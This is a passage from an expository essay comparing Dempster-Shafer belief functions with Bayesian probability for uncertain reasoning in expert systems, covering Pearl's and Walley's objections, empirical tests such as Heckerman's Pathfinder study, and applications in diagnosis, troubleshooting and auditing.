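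| minC (Daniel) | shared among the answers involved | 0.0199 | 0.3267 each on meningitis, contusion and "meningitis or contusion" |
| Yamada | split as a compromise | 0.0003 | 0.4999 each on meningitis and contusion |

Some of these rules give different results depending on the order of the evidence, which removes one reason belief functions were attractive for expert systems. Suppose a third doctor agrees exactly with the first, who favours meningitis. If the program applies Yager's rule to the two who disagree and then adds the third, meningitis gets 0.99. If it combines the two who agree and then adds the one who disagrees, meningitis gets nothing, contusion gets 0.02 and almost all of the remaining 0.98 is uncommitted. A program can avoid this by waiting to reassign the conflict until it has combined all the evidence, but then it leaves almost all the belief uncommitted, even though two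 of the three doctors agree.

Researchers continue to propose repairs. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) tests its method on highly conflicting evidence and judges neither Dempster's rule nor Yager's robust enough to handle it. *FNBT* (2025) presents another method and notes that Dempster's rule can't be used when the conflict is total, because it would divide by zero. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) turns to possibility theory, which grades how possible and how necessary each answer is. It assesses each diagnosis separately for each doctor, so the tumour stays at 0.01. This removes the startling answer, but the doctors have still ruled out each other's diagnoses, and someone has to decide whether to believe them. Zadeh's example is a weak test of whether a rule gives sensible answers, because the sensible answer depends on facts about the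 doctors that the example leaves out.

In some problems, removing the contradictions is wrong however reliable the sources are. Judea Pearl gave the example of scheduling a building project. Suppose the builder needs either concrete or steel, and there is a 30% chance that concrete will run out and a 20% chance that steel will. The chance that the builder will have to use steel is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%, and the chance that both will run out and the project will fail is 6%. Dempster's rule treats the failure as a contradiction, deletes it and gives 25.5% for steel. Deleting contradictions makes sense for truthful witnesses, who can't contradict each other, but here it removes an outcome that could happen.

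### Pearl's objections

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interprets a degree of belief as the probability that the evidence proves an answer, but users of an expert system usually want the probability that the answer is true. An engineer looking for a fault in a circuit wants to know how likely it is that a component is broken. If the engineer instead asks how likely it is that nothing else could explain the fault, they may replace the wrong part.

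Pearl also found that belief functions can't express some simple kinds of partial knowledge. Suppose two coins are each fair but may be linked in some unknown way. Any of the four joint results might be impossible, so each should have a belief of 0. "First coin heads", "first coin tails", "second coin heads" and "second coin tails" should each have a belief of 0.5. Each of these four events is a pair of joint results, and since the single results have no mass, each pair must have a mass of 0.5. The four masses add up to 2, but the total can only be 1.

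His examples with if-then rules matter more for expert systems. Suppose a jaundice patient has either hepatitis or cirrhosis, and a certain complication develops in 90% of patients with hepatitis and 70% of those with cirrhosis. Either way, the chance of the complication is at least 70%. System builders commonly turned each rule into a mass on "the patient doesn't have the disease, or gets the complication". A program can then prove that the complication will occur only if both rules hold, so the belief is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If a physician splits hepatitis into three types, each with the same 90% rate, the belief falls to 0.51, although nobody has learned anything that makes the complication less likely.

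A program can also apply rules in this form backwards. Pearl imagines one rule that intelligent people are popular and another that fat people are unpopular. Given that Joe is fat, the program concludes that he is unpopular and then, by reversing the first rule, that he is probably not intelligent. System builders added special provisions to block such conclusions, but Pearl doubted that a theory that needed them adequately described reasoning from evidence.

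Shafer told Pearl that belief functions are useful when someone can state the evidence as probabilities about one question and then relate that question to another. The example of Fred's truthfulness and the state of the streets fits this description, but a general rule with exceptions does not. Shafer thus defends the theory by limiting where it applies, and the limit is a large one for programs like MYCIN, whose knowledge consisted mostly of such rules.

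### Knowing in advance that you will change your mind

Pearl's objection to updating uses a puzzle about three prisoners, one of whom will be found guilty. Each is equally likely to be the one. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be found innocent, and the jailer names prisoner 2. If prisoner 3 is guilty, the jailer had to name prisoner 2. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how he chooses.

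Let *x* be the chance that the jailer names prisoner 2 when prisoner 1 is guilty. If he names prisoner 2, Bayes's theorem gives prisoner 1 a probability of guilt of x/(1 + x), which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The belief-function analysis puts 1/3 on each prisoner's guilt and leaves the jailer's choice open. Once he names prisoner 2, Dempster's rule removes that prisoner's third and rescales the other two, so the belief and plausibility that prisoner 1 is guilty are both exactly 1/2. The same happens if he names prisoner 3, so the belief that prisoner 1 is guilty rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer answers, and the uncertainty about his choice disappears from the result.

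In Walley's more extreme example, a process produces a number from 1 to 10,000. There is a 99% chance that it picks at random and a 1% chance that it works in some unknown way. Whatever number comes up, Dempster's rule cuts the belief in a random pick from 0.99 to less than 0.01. The chance that the process would pick at random and produce that number was only 0.000099, but the rule leaves the full 0.01 on the unknown way because it might have produced the number. Someone who knew you used the rule could bet with you before and after the draw and be sure of winning.

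A defender of belief functions can reply, as Shafer did, that a degree of belief does not bound an unknown probability. Walley agrees on this point, and Philippe Smets took the same view in Clark and colleagues' collection. In Smets's version of the theory, the transferable belief model, a mass is a share of belief that supports a set of answers but, for lack of information, no narrower set. On this view, the vanishing interval in the prisoners puzzle doesn't matter.

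The reply doesn't help people who act on their beliefs, as users of expert systems do. Pearl argues that if you would take an action whatever the jailer said, you should take it without asking him. Prisoner 1 might wait at a belief of 1/3 but try to escape at 1/2. He would then pay for the jailer's answer, even though either answer would lead him to try to escape.

Pearl has another example, which doesn't involve rescaling. Peter will toss a coin to guess whether Mary's sandwich is ham or turkey, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter is right. Before Paul knows the filling, neither result of the toss guarantees a win, so his belief that he will win is 0. Once he learns the filling, whichever it is, his belief becomes 1/2. Smets recommended turning masses into probabilities when a decision must be made, by dividing each mass equally among the answers in its set. This fixes Paul's case, giving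 him 1/2 both before and after he learns the filling, but it still raises the prisoner's probability from 1/3 to 1/2.

Critics had asked since the 1970s how a degree of belief should guide action. Shafer named Terrence Fine, Isaac Levi, Dennis Lindley, Seidenfeld and Peter Williams among them, and noted that most were also dissatisfied with the Bayesian theory. He answered with the comparison to a randomly coded message, which explains what a belief of 0.8 means but not why anyone should bet on it. I think Pearl and Walley are right that a system meant to guide decisions needs both explanations.

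### Does anyone need the theory?

Pearl's remaining argument is about pooling evidence, where he thought belief functions were most useful. An analyst can turn any belief function into likelihoods by taking the plausibility of each single answer, as with the masses for the Turkana skulls. Multiplying these likelihoods by a full set of priors gives the same result as Dempster's rule with less work, so anyone who has those priors doesn't need the rule.

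Pearl did see a use for belief functions in communicating with people. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure" expects the listener's belief to go up. Treating the 20% as a probability could lower that belief, but treating it as a mass gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, in favour. A program could accept such statements as masses and convert them to likelihood ratios.

Lindley's challenge, that probability can do anything another method can do and do it better, is persuasive when the analyst can get the necessary probabilities. It is weaker when one is missing, such as how often Fred's careless remarks are true. The analyst can invent a value and get an answer, but nobody has shown that this answer is better than the other method's.

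Lemmer thought the missing numbers were a worse problem for belief functions, which may need a mass for every set of answers. He added that eliciting probabilities from experts is already hard, that the meaning of masses is less intuitive, and that nobody had a general technique for eliciting masses.

In practice the number of masses is usually much smaller. The belief functions for the Turkana skulls used eight masses, while the Bayesian table had fifteen priors and ratios. Lemmer's complaint about technique is harder to answer. He observed that most published examples went straight from a description of the evidence to a belief function, and Shafer arrived at his 0.80 for the partition in his house in much the same way.

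In the same collection, the statistician David Spiegelhalter argued that an expert system by definition handles many cases, and that only probability lets its builders systematically criticise and improve it as the cases accumulate. His argument agrees with half of Shafer's forecast and casts doubt on whether the other half applies to expert systems.

### Lower and upper probabilities

A person who lacks some of the numbers can use lower and upper probabilities, which Walley recommends, instead of inventing the numbers or using Dempster's rule. He defines your lower probability of rain as the highest price you would pay for a ticket worth one dollar if it rains, and your upper probability as the lowest price at which you would sell one. At prices between the two, you need not buy or sell.

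Even quite loose judgments can lead to probability bounds that no belief function can represent. Walley gives the example of a football match and three statements: the home team probably won't win, a win is more probable than a draw, and a draw is more probable than a loss. If *w*, *d* and *l* are the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, the statements mean that *w* is at most 1/2 and that *w* ≥ *d* ≥ *l*. The most extreme distributions that satisfy these conditions are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). So a win has a probability between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. A belief function with these bounds as its beliefs and plausibilities would need a mass of −1/12 on the whole frame, but masses can't be negative.

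Kyburg, in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating*, showed that belief functions are a special case of sets of probability distributions, and that Dempster's rule gives intervals that lie within those from updating every distribution in the set and are sometimes narrower. In the prisoners puzzle, Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, while updating the whole set gives an interval from 0 to 1/2. The extra precision requires an assumption, and Walley's method makes the user state that assumption.

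The drawback of Walley's method is that its conclusions are often vague. Suppose all penguins are birds and at least 99.9% of birds fly. The method gives no conclusion about whether penguins fly, which is right because penguins may all be among the exceptions. It would also give no conclusion about a kind of bird that does fly, until someone added a judgment such as that the kind is typical of birds.

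Rough limits on the unknown probabilities can be enough to avoid an uninformative answer. If the prior probability that the streets are slippery is at least 0.1, and Fred's careless remarks are right at least half the time, then the probability that the streets are slippery, given his report, is at least 0.50.

Walley's approach doesn't settle what independence means either. Suppose two witnesses, each with a credibility of 1/2, report two unrelated events. The lower probability that both events happened or neither did is 1/4 by Dempster's rule and 1/3 under Walley's definition of independence. It is 1/2 if the analyst considers every ordinary probability distribution in which the events are independent. Walley did not know which definition was most suitable in practice. The calculations also become impractical in large systems with many judgments of independence.

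### When nobody can check the sources

The objections about dependence and reliability are the most serious for Shafer's unusual combinations of evidence, because a combination that has never occurred before has no record of how often its sources fail together. Pearl's examples with rules matter less here because they concern general knowledge more than single reports, and the number of masses matters little when each report needs only one or two.

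A designer can at least check how much this ignorance matters. Suppose the designer knows only that Fred is truthful 80% of the time and the thermometer works 99% of the time. The chance that Fred is truthful while the thermometer is broken could be anything from 0 to 0.01. Across that range, belief that the streets are slippery varies from 0 to 0.048, and belief that they are safe varies from 0.950 to 0.952. The conclusion that the streets are safe holds however the two sources depend on each other, because the thermometer is so much more reliable than Fred.

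When two witnesses who are each reliable 80% of the time contradict each other, Dempster's rule gives each story a belief of 0.44 if the witnesses are independent. If their dependence is unknown, the belief in each story could be anything from 0 to 0.5. If they agree and their dependence is unknown, the belief in their common story could be anything from 0.8 to 1.

The reliability figures may also not apply when the sources disagree, because they come from ordinary occasions. Fred's 80% covers remarks on all sorts of subjects, most of which no thermometer contradicted. The thermometer's 99% comes from years when it was newer. The result depends heavily on the 99%, and one disagreement isn't enough to tell whether that figure is still right. The designer can discount both sources, but has no record from which to set the size of the discount.

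## What happened when the methods were tried on the same problem?

In the 1980s many builders of expert systems thought the choice of method made little difference to the answers. Heckerman (1988) recalled in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* that at least one researcher had argued this at each of the first three annual workshops on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. There was almost no evidence either way. Wise and Henrion (1986) looked for experiments on the question and found none, so they proposed a way to run them in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*.

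### Measuring the distance from probability

Wise and Henrion start with a set of rules, work out the probabilities that the rules imply, run another method on the same rules, and measure how far its conclusions are from those probabilities.

The first step needs an assumption, because a few rules never determine all the probabilities. Wise and Henrion used the maximum-entropy distribution, which agrees with the rules and otherwise adds as little information as possible. If the only known facts are that one event has a probability of 0.3 and another a probability of 0.2, this distribution makes the two events independent. When data about a case arrive, they change the distribution as little as needed to fit the data. They scored an answer 1 for a perfect match with the resulting probabilities, 0 for a match no better than random guessing, and −1 for the worst possible answer.

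They tried the framework on nine published rules for diagnosing four kinds of nuclear reactor accident and added two rules about how often no accident or only one accident would occur. In each of four tests, they set the evidence for one kind of accident to 95% and all the other evidence to 5%. In the test for which they printed results, the average error on the intermediate conclusions was 0.08 for a simple probability model that assumed independence, 0.24 for MYCIN's method, 0.26 for belief functions and 0.36 for fuzzy logic. Belief functions scored slightly worse than random guessing in all four tests.

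Wise and Henrion explained this last result with a version of Shafer's example about Fred. If there is even a tiny chance that Fred is truthful but you misheard him, his being truthful no longer guarantees that the streets are slippery, and the belief that they are slippery drops from 0.8 to 0. None of the reactor rules was certain, so no combination of symptom and accident was impossible, and the belief functions gave no support to any answer.

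But a user of belief functions would normally add the chance of mishearing to the chance that the message means nothing. If you mishear Fred 1% of the time, the belief drops from 0.8 to 0.792. In the same way, a rule that holds 70% of the time would put a mass of 0.7 on its conclusion. Wise and Henrion therefore tested one poor way of turning rules into belief functions. They said the scores should be read with this problem in mind and suggested that someone run a fairer test.

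The later studies in this series left out belief functions. *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (Wise, 1986) tested six methods on 36 small sets of rules. The most robust was a probability model that treated findings as conditionally independent, with a worst score of 0.64, compared with 0.52 for MYCIN's method. Three others, including PROSPECTOR's, did worse than random guessing on at least some of the sets.

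Wise also tried to repair MYCIN. If a finding raises the probability of a disease, the absence of that finding must lower the probability, but MYCIN ignored a rule whose condition was false. When Wise added the missing response, the worst score fell from 0.52 to 0.01, because this fault and a second one had been partly cancelling each other out. The second fault was that a rule with several conditions responded to only one of them. When the conditions pointed in different directions, the original program often left the probability unchanged, while the repaired one changed it a lot because of a single condition.

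These tests used the official definitions of each method's numbers, but people building real systems adjusted the numbers until the program gave good answers. In *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, Wise, Perrin and colleagues (1987) therefore gave each method its best possible numbers. They generated 109 random problems with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, tried 25 combinations of evidence on each, and had a computer search for the numbers that brought each method's answers closest to the probabilities.

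| Method, after tuning | Numbers needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the effects of the evidence | 3 | 0.048 |
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 |

Once tuned, MYCIN and PROSPECTOR did no better than simple addition and failed on the same problems. Suppose a machine breaks down 10% of the time when it shows no warning signs and 20% of the time when it shows either one of two. Addition predicts 30% when it shows both. If the true figure is 90%, no choice of addition's three numbers (a base rate and an increase for each sign) can fit all four cases. The independence model can fit them because it has a separate number for each combination of evidence. Wise (1987), in *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance*, found that the independence model performed better even on problems chosen to suit the rule-based methods.

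All these studies measure how far each method's answer is from the answer from probability theory. Another method can therefore at best tie with the Bayesian one, and a large difference is an error only if one already accepts the probabilities as correct.

### The expert who noticed the change

Pathfinder, a much larger system, covered 51 diseases of the lymph nodes and used more than 100 microscopic features and about 30 other findings. Its first version used a method inspired by the Dempster-Shafer theory, which was popular in Heckerman's research group at Stanford. The pathologist who had supplied the knowledge thought it worked fairly well. The group then switched the program to Bayes's theorem without telling him. After running a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

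Heckerman followed this up with a formal test of three methods, all working from the same probabilities that the pathologist had supplied:

- **Simple Bayes** applies Bayes's theorem and treats the findings as independent given each disease.
- **Odds-likelihood updating** treats the findings as independent both when a disease is present and when it is absent. It updates each disease separately, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It is closely related to MYCIN's certainty factors.
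- **The "naive Dempster-Shafer" method** considers each disease on its own. For each finding, it puts a mass on the disease equal to the probability of the disease given that finding alone, and leaves the rest uncommitted. It then combines the masses by Dempster's rule.

The third method has two serious flaws. The first is that it counts a disease's prior probability as new evidence with every finding. Suppose gallstones have a prior probability of 0.3 and a finding is equally common in every disease, so it is no evidence. The probability of gallstones given the finding is still 0.3, and the method counts this 0.3 in their favour. After five such findings, the belief in gallstones is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. The second flaw is that the method cannot count evidence against a disease. A finding that never occurs with gallstones gives them a mass of 0, which leaves the earlier belief unchanged. Heckerman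 thought this second flaw probably did more harm.

Heckerman took 26 old cases at random, each with a different diagnosis, from those that other hospitals had sent to the expert pathologist. A trainee pathologist recorded what was visible on the slides. The expert read these notes and wrote down his probabilities for the diseases. He then saw the three methods' answers in random order, rated each from 0 to 10, and could revise his own. Heckerman dropped two cases in which the notes confused the expert and both simple Bayes and odds-likelihood updating gave every disease a probability of zero.

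Heckerman also measured how much each misdiagnosis mattered. Mistaking a viral infection for cat-scratch disease means a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, but mistaking Hodgkin's disease for a viral infection can cut the chance of a cure from 90% to less than 20%. He asked the expert to imagine having each disease and receiving each wrong diagnosis, then to say what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. For small harms, he asked how much the expert would pay to avoid them and converted the amount to micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) at $10 each. The expert would pay $100, or 10 micromorts, to avoid the antibiotics. Grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook cut the number of judgments from 2,601 to 676, and collecting them took about 20 hours.

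| Method | Matched the best diagnosis by the expert's probabilities | Average extra harm, in micromorts | Expert's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 | 831 | 8.5 |
| Odds-likelihood updating | 17 of 24 | 831 | 7.3 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 of 24 | 10,587 | 0.03 |

Using the naive Dempster-Shafer method instead of simple Bayes was as bad as an extra 1% risk of death. Heckerman calculated that a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand.

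The two Bayesian-style methods led to the same decisions, although the expert preferred simple Bayes. Odds-likelihood updating tends to spread the probability too widely across diseases. In an example with Heckerman's numbers, three diseases start out equally likely and produce each finding 80%, 60% and 20% of the time. After ten such findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 95%, while odds-likelihood updating gives it 57%. In five of the 24 cases, however, the expert preferred the wider spread. Heckerman thought this was because some findings were not independent, so simple Bayes had counted the same evidence twice.

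The result is strong evidence against the method Heckerman tested, but much weaker evidence against belief functions in general. The group had priors and likelihoods for every disease, and Dempster's rule gives the same answers as simple Bayes when those numbers are entered correctly. Heckerman described the method as a warning about what novices can do with a conflicting literature, and advised against extending his results to other fields.

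The test also favored simple Bayes somewhat. The expert who judged the answers had also supplied the probabilities. Heckerman compared the methods with the expert's opinion instead of the true diagnosis because a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. Simple Bayes had failed completely in the two excluded cases.

### Sixty people build the same system

A test with one expert cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the person using it. For *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (1989), Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues therefore recruited 60 volunteers at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas and randomly assigned ten to each of six methods.

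The volunteers first learned to diagnose an imaginary machine from its temperature and pressure. In each case they guessed whether it was working and then saw the right answer, continuing until they were right about 85% of the time, close to the best possible. The machine was malfunctioning in 10% of cases when both readings were normal, 20% when one was high and 90% when both were high. Each volunteer then built a small expert system with the assigned method, tested and adjusted it until satisfied, and ran it on 30 new cases.

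The volunteers who used belief functions chose the temperatures and pressures that would support "working" or "malfunctioning" to degrees of 0.5 and 0.999, and the reading that would support neither. The program filled in the values between these points and used Dempster's rule to combine the two readings. EMYCIN was MYCIN without its medical knowledge. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that 30% of the test cases had one normal and one high reading, which matches the probabilities used to generate the cases.

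| Method | Correct when readings agreed | Correct when readings disagreed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 90% | 31% | 72% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% | 67% |
| Independence model | 87% | 74% | 83% |
| Linear regression | 85% | 53% | 75% |
| Fuzzy logic | 84% | 57% | 76% |
| Belief functions | 93% | 60% | 83% |

The methods did about equally well when the readings agreed. When the readings conflicted, the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems were right less than half the time, although always answering "working" would have given the right answer about 80% of the time. Only these two methods scored significantly lower on conflicting readings than every method scored on readings that agreed.

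The volunteers had learned the right answers. During training, those who used EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR were no more likely than the others to guess "malfunction" for mixed readings. But the strengths they entered for mixed readings averaged between 0.59 and 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 to 0.50 for the other methods. Vaughan and colleagues suggested that users of the two rule-based methods could not adjust a system to both kinds of case at once because they found it hard to see how their numbers interacted.

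Belief functions did as well overall as the independence model, even though the test used a single machine with fixed chances, where Shafer expected Bayesian methods to have the advantage. Their weakness on mixed readings is understandable, because Dempster's rule gives a tie if a normal reading supports "working" exactly as strongly as a high one supports "malfunctioning". To get the right answer, a builder has to give the normal reading more weight. For example, if a normal reading gives support of 0.8 to "working" and a high one gives 0.6 to "malfunctioning", the combined beliefs are 0.62 and 0.23 when the readings disagree, and the belief in a malfunction is 0.84 when both are high. At least one volunteer in every group still built a very accurate system.

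With ten people per method, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. The researchers also pointed out that a few minutes of training on two readings is not much like years of professional experience. The experiment tested how easily people could use each method, not how well the method can perform in skilled hands.

### One railway fault, worked out both ways

Verbert, Babuška and De Schutter (2017), of Delft University of Technology, compared the two theories on fault diagnosis, where measurements are imprecise and the experts' knowledge is incomplete. In *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer reasoning for knowledge-based fault diagnosis*, they worked through one example with both theories.

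Railways detect a train when its wheels short-circuit a current passed through the rails. If the rails conduct badly, an empty section looks occupied and trains have to wait. In the example, the cause is either a defect in the rail or an electrical disturbance. A rail defect affects one section and usually gets worse at an increasing rate. A disturbance is abrupt or intermittent and usually affects other sections of the same track. The evidence is that the problem has a 30% chance of being intermittent, that it is certainly either abrupt or intermittent, and that a source with 80% reliability reports trouble in other sections.

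The Bayesian analysis gave an electrical disturbance a probability of 0.983. The belief-function analysis gave it a belief of 0.97 and left 0.03 uncommitted. The researchers then changed one rule so that electrical disturbances were always intermittent. The Bayesian probability rose only slightly, to 0.985, but the belief fell to 0.72, with 0.05 assigned to a rail defect, 0.02 uncommitted and 0.21 in conflict.

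Much of the difference comes from the 70% chance that the problem was not intermittent. The Bayesian analysis divided this equally among the three other patterns, so abrupt onset got 0.23, less than the 0.30 for intermittent. The belief-function analysis assigned the 0.70 to the three patterns as a group. When the second item of evidence ruled out two of them, all 0.70 went to abrupt onset, which the new rule made incompatible with an electrical disturbance. No evidence supported either allocation. If the 70% is an ordinary probability, the chance of abrupt onset after the second item could be anything from 0 to 0.70, and the belief-function analysis used 0.70.

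The reported conflict of 0.21 also covers only the last step. An earlier use of Dempster's rule had discarded a conflict of 0.595 and rescaled the rest. The total conflict was 0.68, a much stronger warning that something in the rules or evidence is wrong. With rescaling throughout, the belief in an electrical disturbance is 0.91.

An earlier version of the comparison, Verbert, De Schutter and Babuška (2015), *Reasoning under uncertainty for knowledge-based fault diagnosis*, shows how much the result can depend on how the evidence is entered. Its Bayesian analysis used a single value for each uncertain observation. It used a value with a probability of 0.56, ignored the alternative with a probability of 0.44, and gave the fault a probability of 1. Bayes's theorem doesn't require a single value, and weighting both values by their probabilities gives the fault a probability of about 0.965, almost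 the same as the belief of 0.96 from the belief-function method.

These examples can show where the methods differ, but not which is more accurate, because the evidence was invented and there was no real fault to find. Verbert and colleagues preferred Bayesian networks when the information was nearly complete, because these need fewer numbers and less computation and are easier to follow and update. When the information was incomplete or contradictory, they found the belief-function result more informative because it showed how much was unknown.

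Cobb and Shenoy (2003) reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *A Comparison of Bayesian and Belief Function Reasoning*. They held that the two theories have roughly the same expressive power and that a model in either can be converted to the other. But people who start with the same evidence may still build models that aren't equivalent, as the Delft researchers and Heckerman's group did.

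A belief function can be converted to probabilities in more than one way. In the murder case with the short-sighted witness and the blond hair, Smets's method divides each mass equally among the suspects it covers and gives John a probability of 0.73. Rescaling the suspects' plausibilities to add up to 1 gives him 0.625.

### What a fair test of unusual combinations would need

Pathfinder's cases all came from one expert's referrals, and Vaughan's machine had fixed chances. In such settings a Bayesian has or can get the numbers the method needs. Good Bayesian results there agree with the first half of Shafer's forecast but do not test the second half.

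In an example from Laskey's paper, a spy tries to find out whether the enemy will attack, then sends a code word. She picks the first of two codes with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The word that arrives is "banana", which means "no attack" in the second code and "couldn't tell" in the first. Belief functions therefore give a belief of 2/3 that there will be no attack. Now suppose that in the first code "banana" can mean either. The first code still doesn't settle the matter, so the belief stays at 2/3. But a Bayesian takes into account that a spy who knows there will be no attack is now more likely to send "banana".

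If the spy is as likely to learn that there will be no attack as to learn nothing, a simulation will show that she knew there would be no attack in 2/3 of the "banana" messages in the first version and 3/4 in the second. If she learns it only a quarter as often as she learns nothing, the figures are 1/3 and 3/7. Whoever writes the simulation has to choose how often she learns it, a number the belief-function analysis does not use. A Bayesian who knows that choice will win on average, but one who has to guess it may not.

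Scoring is also difficult because converting a belief function to a single probability removes the distinction between doubt and ignorance. Splitting the 0.2 that Fred's remark leaves uncommitted evenly gives slippery streets a probability of 0.9, the same as the Bayesian answer with *p* and *q* at 0.5, so the two methods would get identical scores.

A fairer score would let people decline to answer. Suppose a wrong decision about the streets loses 10 points and checking them first loses 1.5. Someone who gives slippery streets a probability of 0.9 expects to lose 1 point by acting on Fred's word, so they act. Someone who counts only the committed belief of 0.8 could expect to lose as many as 2 points, so they check. If the true chance is 0.9, checking loses 0.5 points more than acting, on average. If slippery streets are rare and the true chance is 0.5, checking loses 3.5 points fewer. The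 person who checks loses fewer points overall if more than one question in eight is of the second kind. *Comparison of evidence theory and Bayesian theory for uncertainty modeling* also proposes judging the methods by the decisions they lead to, and recommends that a decision-maker calculate both kinds of answer when the evidence is imprecise.

A test of the two methods would need questions that differ from one another, with sources whose individual records are known but which nobody has seen together before. The answers would have to become known later, as when an audit uncovers a fraud or a DNA test settles a disputed family tree. Neither side should pick the questions. The organisers would assign analysts to methods at random, as Vaughan and colleagues did, give them the same evidence, and fix the conversion and the costs in advance. The Bayesian analysts should be free to try a range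 of priors. Nobody should learn the answers until the end, because feedback would gradually provide the records that this kind of problem lacks by definition.

Such a test would need about 325 questions per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 75% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer might be enough if both methods answered the same questions. Pathfinder's test used 24 cases from one field, and the Delft comparison used two versions of one invented fault. None of the comparisons described here put a set of distinct questions to both methods and then checked the answers.

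## Did the two methods end up where the forecast put them?

In 1985 Shafer expected the two methods to find their niches within a few years. Nobody has counted how many expert systems in use rely on each method, so the forecast can be checked only against systems that someone has described. For each one it helps to know how often people used it, where its numbers came from and how its answers were judged.

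### Diagnosis and repair

If the forecast was right, Bayesian methods should have done well in medical diagnosis, because hospitals see the same diseases year after year. One of the most ambitious attempts was MUNIN, a Bayesian network for electromyography. In this examination a doctor records the electrical activity of a patient's muscles and nerves, often through a needle, to find out which are diseased and how.

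Estimating the network's probabilities directly would have meant estimating thousands of conditional probabilities. Andreassen (1987) explained in *MUNIN* that models of how disease damages nerves and muscles cut the job to a manageable size. If a model links the number of surviving nerve fibres to the strength of a signal, for example, nobody has to estimate a separate probability for every combination of the two. MUNIN's numbers depended on an understanding of causes, like the spectator's at the swimming race, whereas the Leeds program relied on counts of past patients.

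Rosenfalck, Andersen and colleagues (1996), in *Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the expert EMG assistant MUNIN*, tested the program on 30 cases from seven experienced electromyographers, the doctors who carry out these examinations. For 11 cases, the doctors each made a diagnosis, tried to agree on one, and then rated MUNIN's answer. For the other 19, the researchers compared MUNIN's answer with the diagnosis of the doctor who supplied the case. The doctors thought MUNIN performed as well as an experienced specialist, and noted that it coped with conflicting findings and with patients with several diseases at once. But with only 30 cases, even a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

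MUNIN grew out of a European project that aimed to build a system robust enough for clinical trials. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes a working prototype but mentions no routine use in hospitals. The same project also produced HUGIN, a general software kit for building Bayesian networks, which did reach the market.

Other programs in this field have similar records. Xiang and colleagues built PAINULIM, a Bayesian-network prototype for painful or impaired arms, and reported good results in a preliminary evaluation with 76 patients. KANDID, another advisory program for electromyography, was tested in conditions closer to everyday work. *KANDID–an EMG decision support system–evaluated in a European multicenter trial* reports that nine specialists at seven laboratories used the program in 159 ordinary examinations and agreed with it about the state of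 the patient's muscles and nerves 81% of the time on average. Agreement with the examining doctor is a weaker standard than the surgeons' findings that settled most diagnoses at Leeds.

Machine faults fit the forecast better than diseases do, because the same faults turn up in thousands of identical machines and the user soon learns whether a repair worked. Microsoft put a Bayesian network for printing problems into Windows 95. Heckerman, who had run the Pathfinder test, worked on the theory with two Microsoft colleagues. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, 1995) gave a simple rule for choosing which repair to try first. If only one thing is wrong, the best first repair is the one with the highest ratio of its chance of working to its cost.

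Suppose reseating a cable has a 20% chance of fixing the printer and takes one minute, while reinstalling the software has a 50% chance and takes ten. Dividing chance by time gives 0.2 per minute for the cable and 0.05 for the software, so the user should try the cable first. That order takes 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9 minutes on average, against 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 10.5 minutes for the reverse. An expert can guess the chances at first, and a company that collects the results can correct them.

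### Audits, intelligence reports and sensors

After moving to the business school at the University of Kansas in 1984, Shafer worked with Rajendra Srivastava on belief functions for financial audits. An auditor has to decide whether a company's accounts contain a serious error, using varied evidence such as the company's internal controls, letters from its customers and its sales trend. As Shafer recalls, little of this evidence involves a statistical model, and the main difficulty is combining it. This problem closely matches his description of different small worlds of experience.

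Auditors already had a formula for the purpose. It multiplies the risk that an error arises, the risk that the company's controls miss it, and the risk that the auditor's own checks miss it. If an auditor has no opinion on the first risk and cautiously sets it at 1, then sets the second at 0.4 and the third at 0.1, the product is 0.04.

The formula makes sense if these numbers are belief functions, but little sense if they are probabilities. A probability of 1 that an error has arisen means that the accounts are certainly wrong, and no evidence could change that. With belief functions, the 1 means that nothing yet supports the accounts. The controls support them to degree 0.6 and the checks to degree 0.9, so the combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, and the remaining 0.04 is uncommitted. This is the rule for agreeing witnesses that Bishop Hooper gave in 1699, as Shafer noticed.

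A Bayesian auditor would need a prior probability of error. If the same two pieces of evidence have likelihood ratios of 0.4 and 0.1, a prior of 0.5 leads to a probability of error of about 0.04. A prior of 0.05 leads to 0.002, and the auditor could safely do less checking. A large accounting firm audits thousands of companies a year, but an estimate of the prior from its records would tend to understate the risk, because the firm learns about an undetected error only if the error later comes to light.

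The Kansas group won grants from the foundation of the accounting firm KPMG, built expert systems that used belief functions, and published in leading accounting journals. Peter Gillett, later a colleague of Shafer's, had built one for an accounting firm before he took his doctorate. Shafer gives no figures for how many audits these systems handled or how often they were right. He mentions that Srivastava later had commercial success with a different kind of product, algorithms for searching financial statements.

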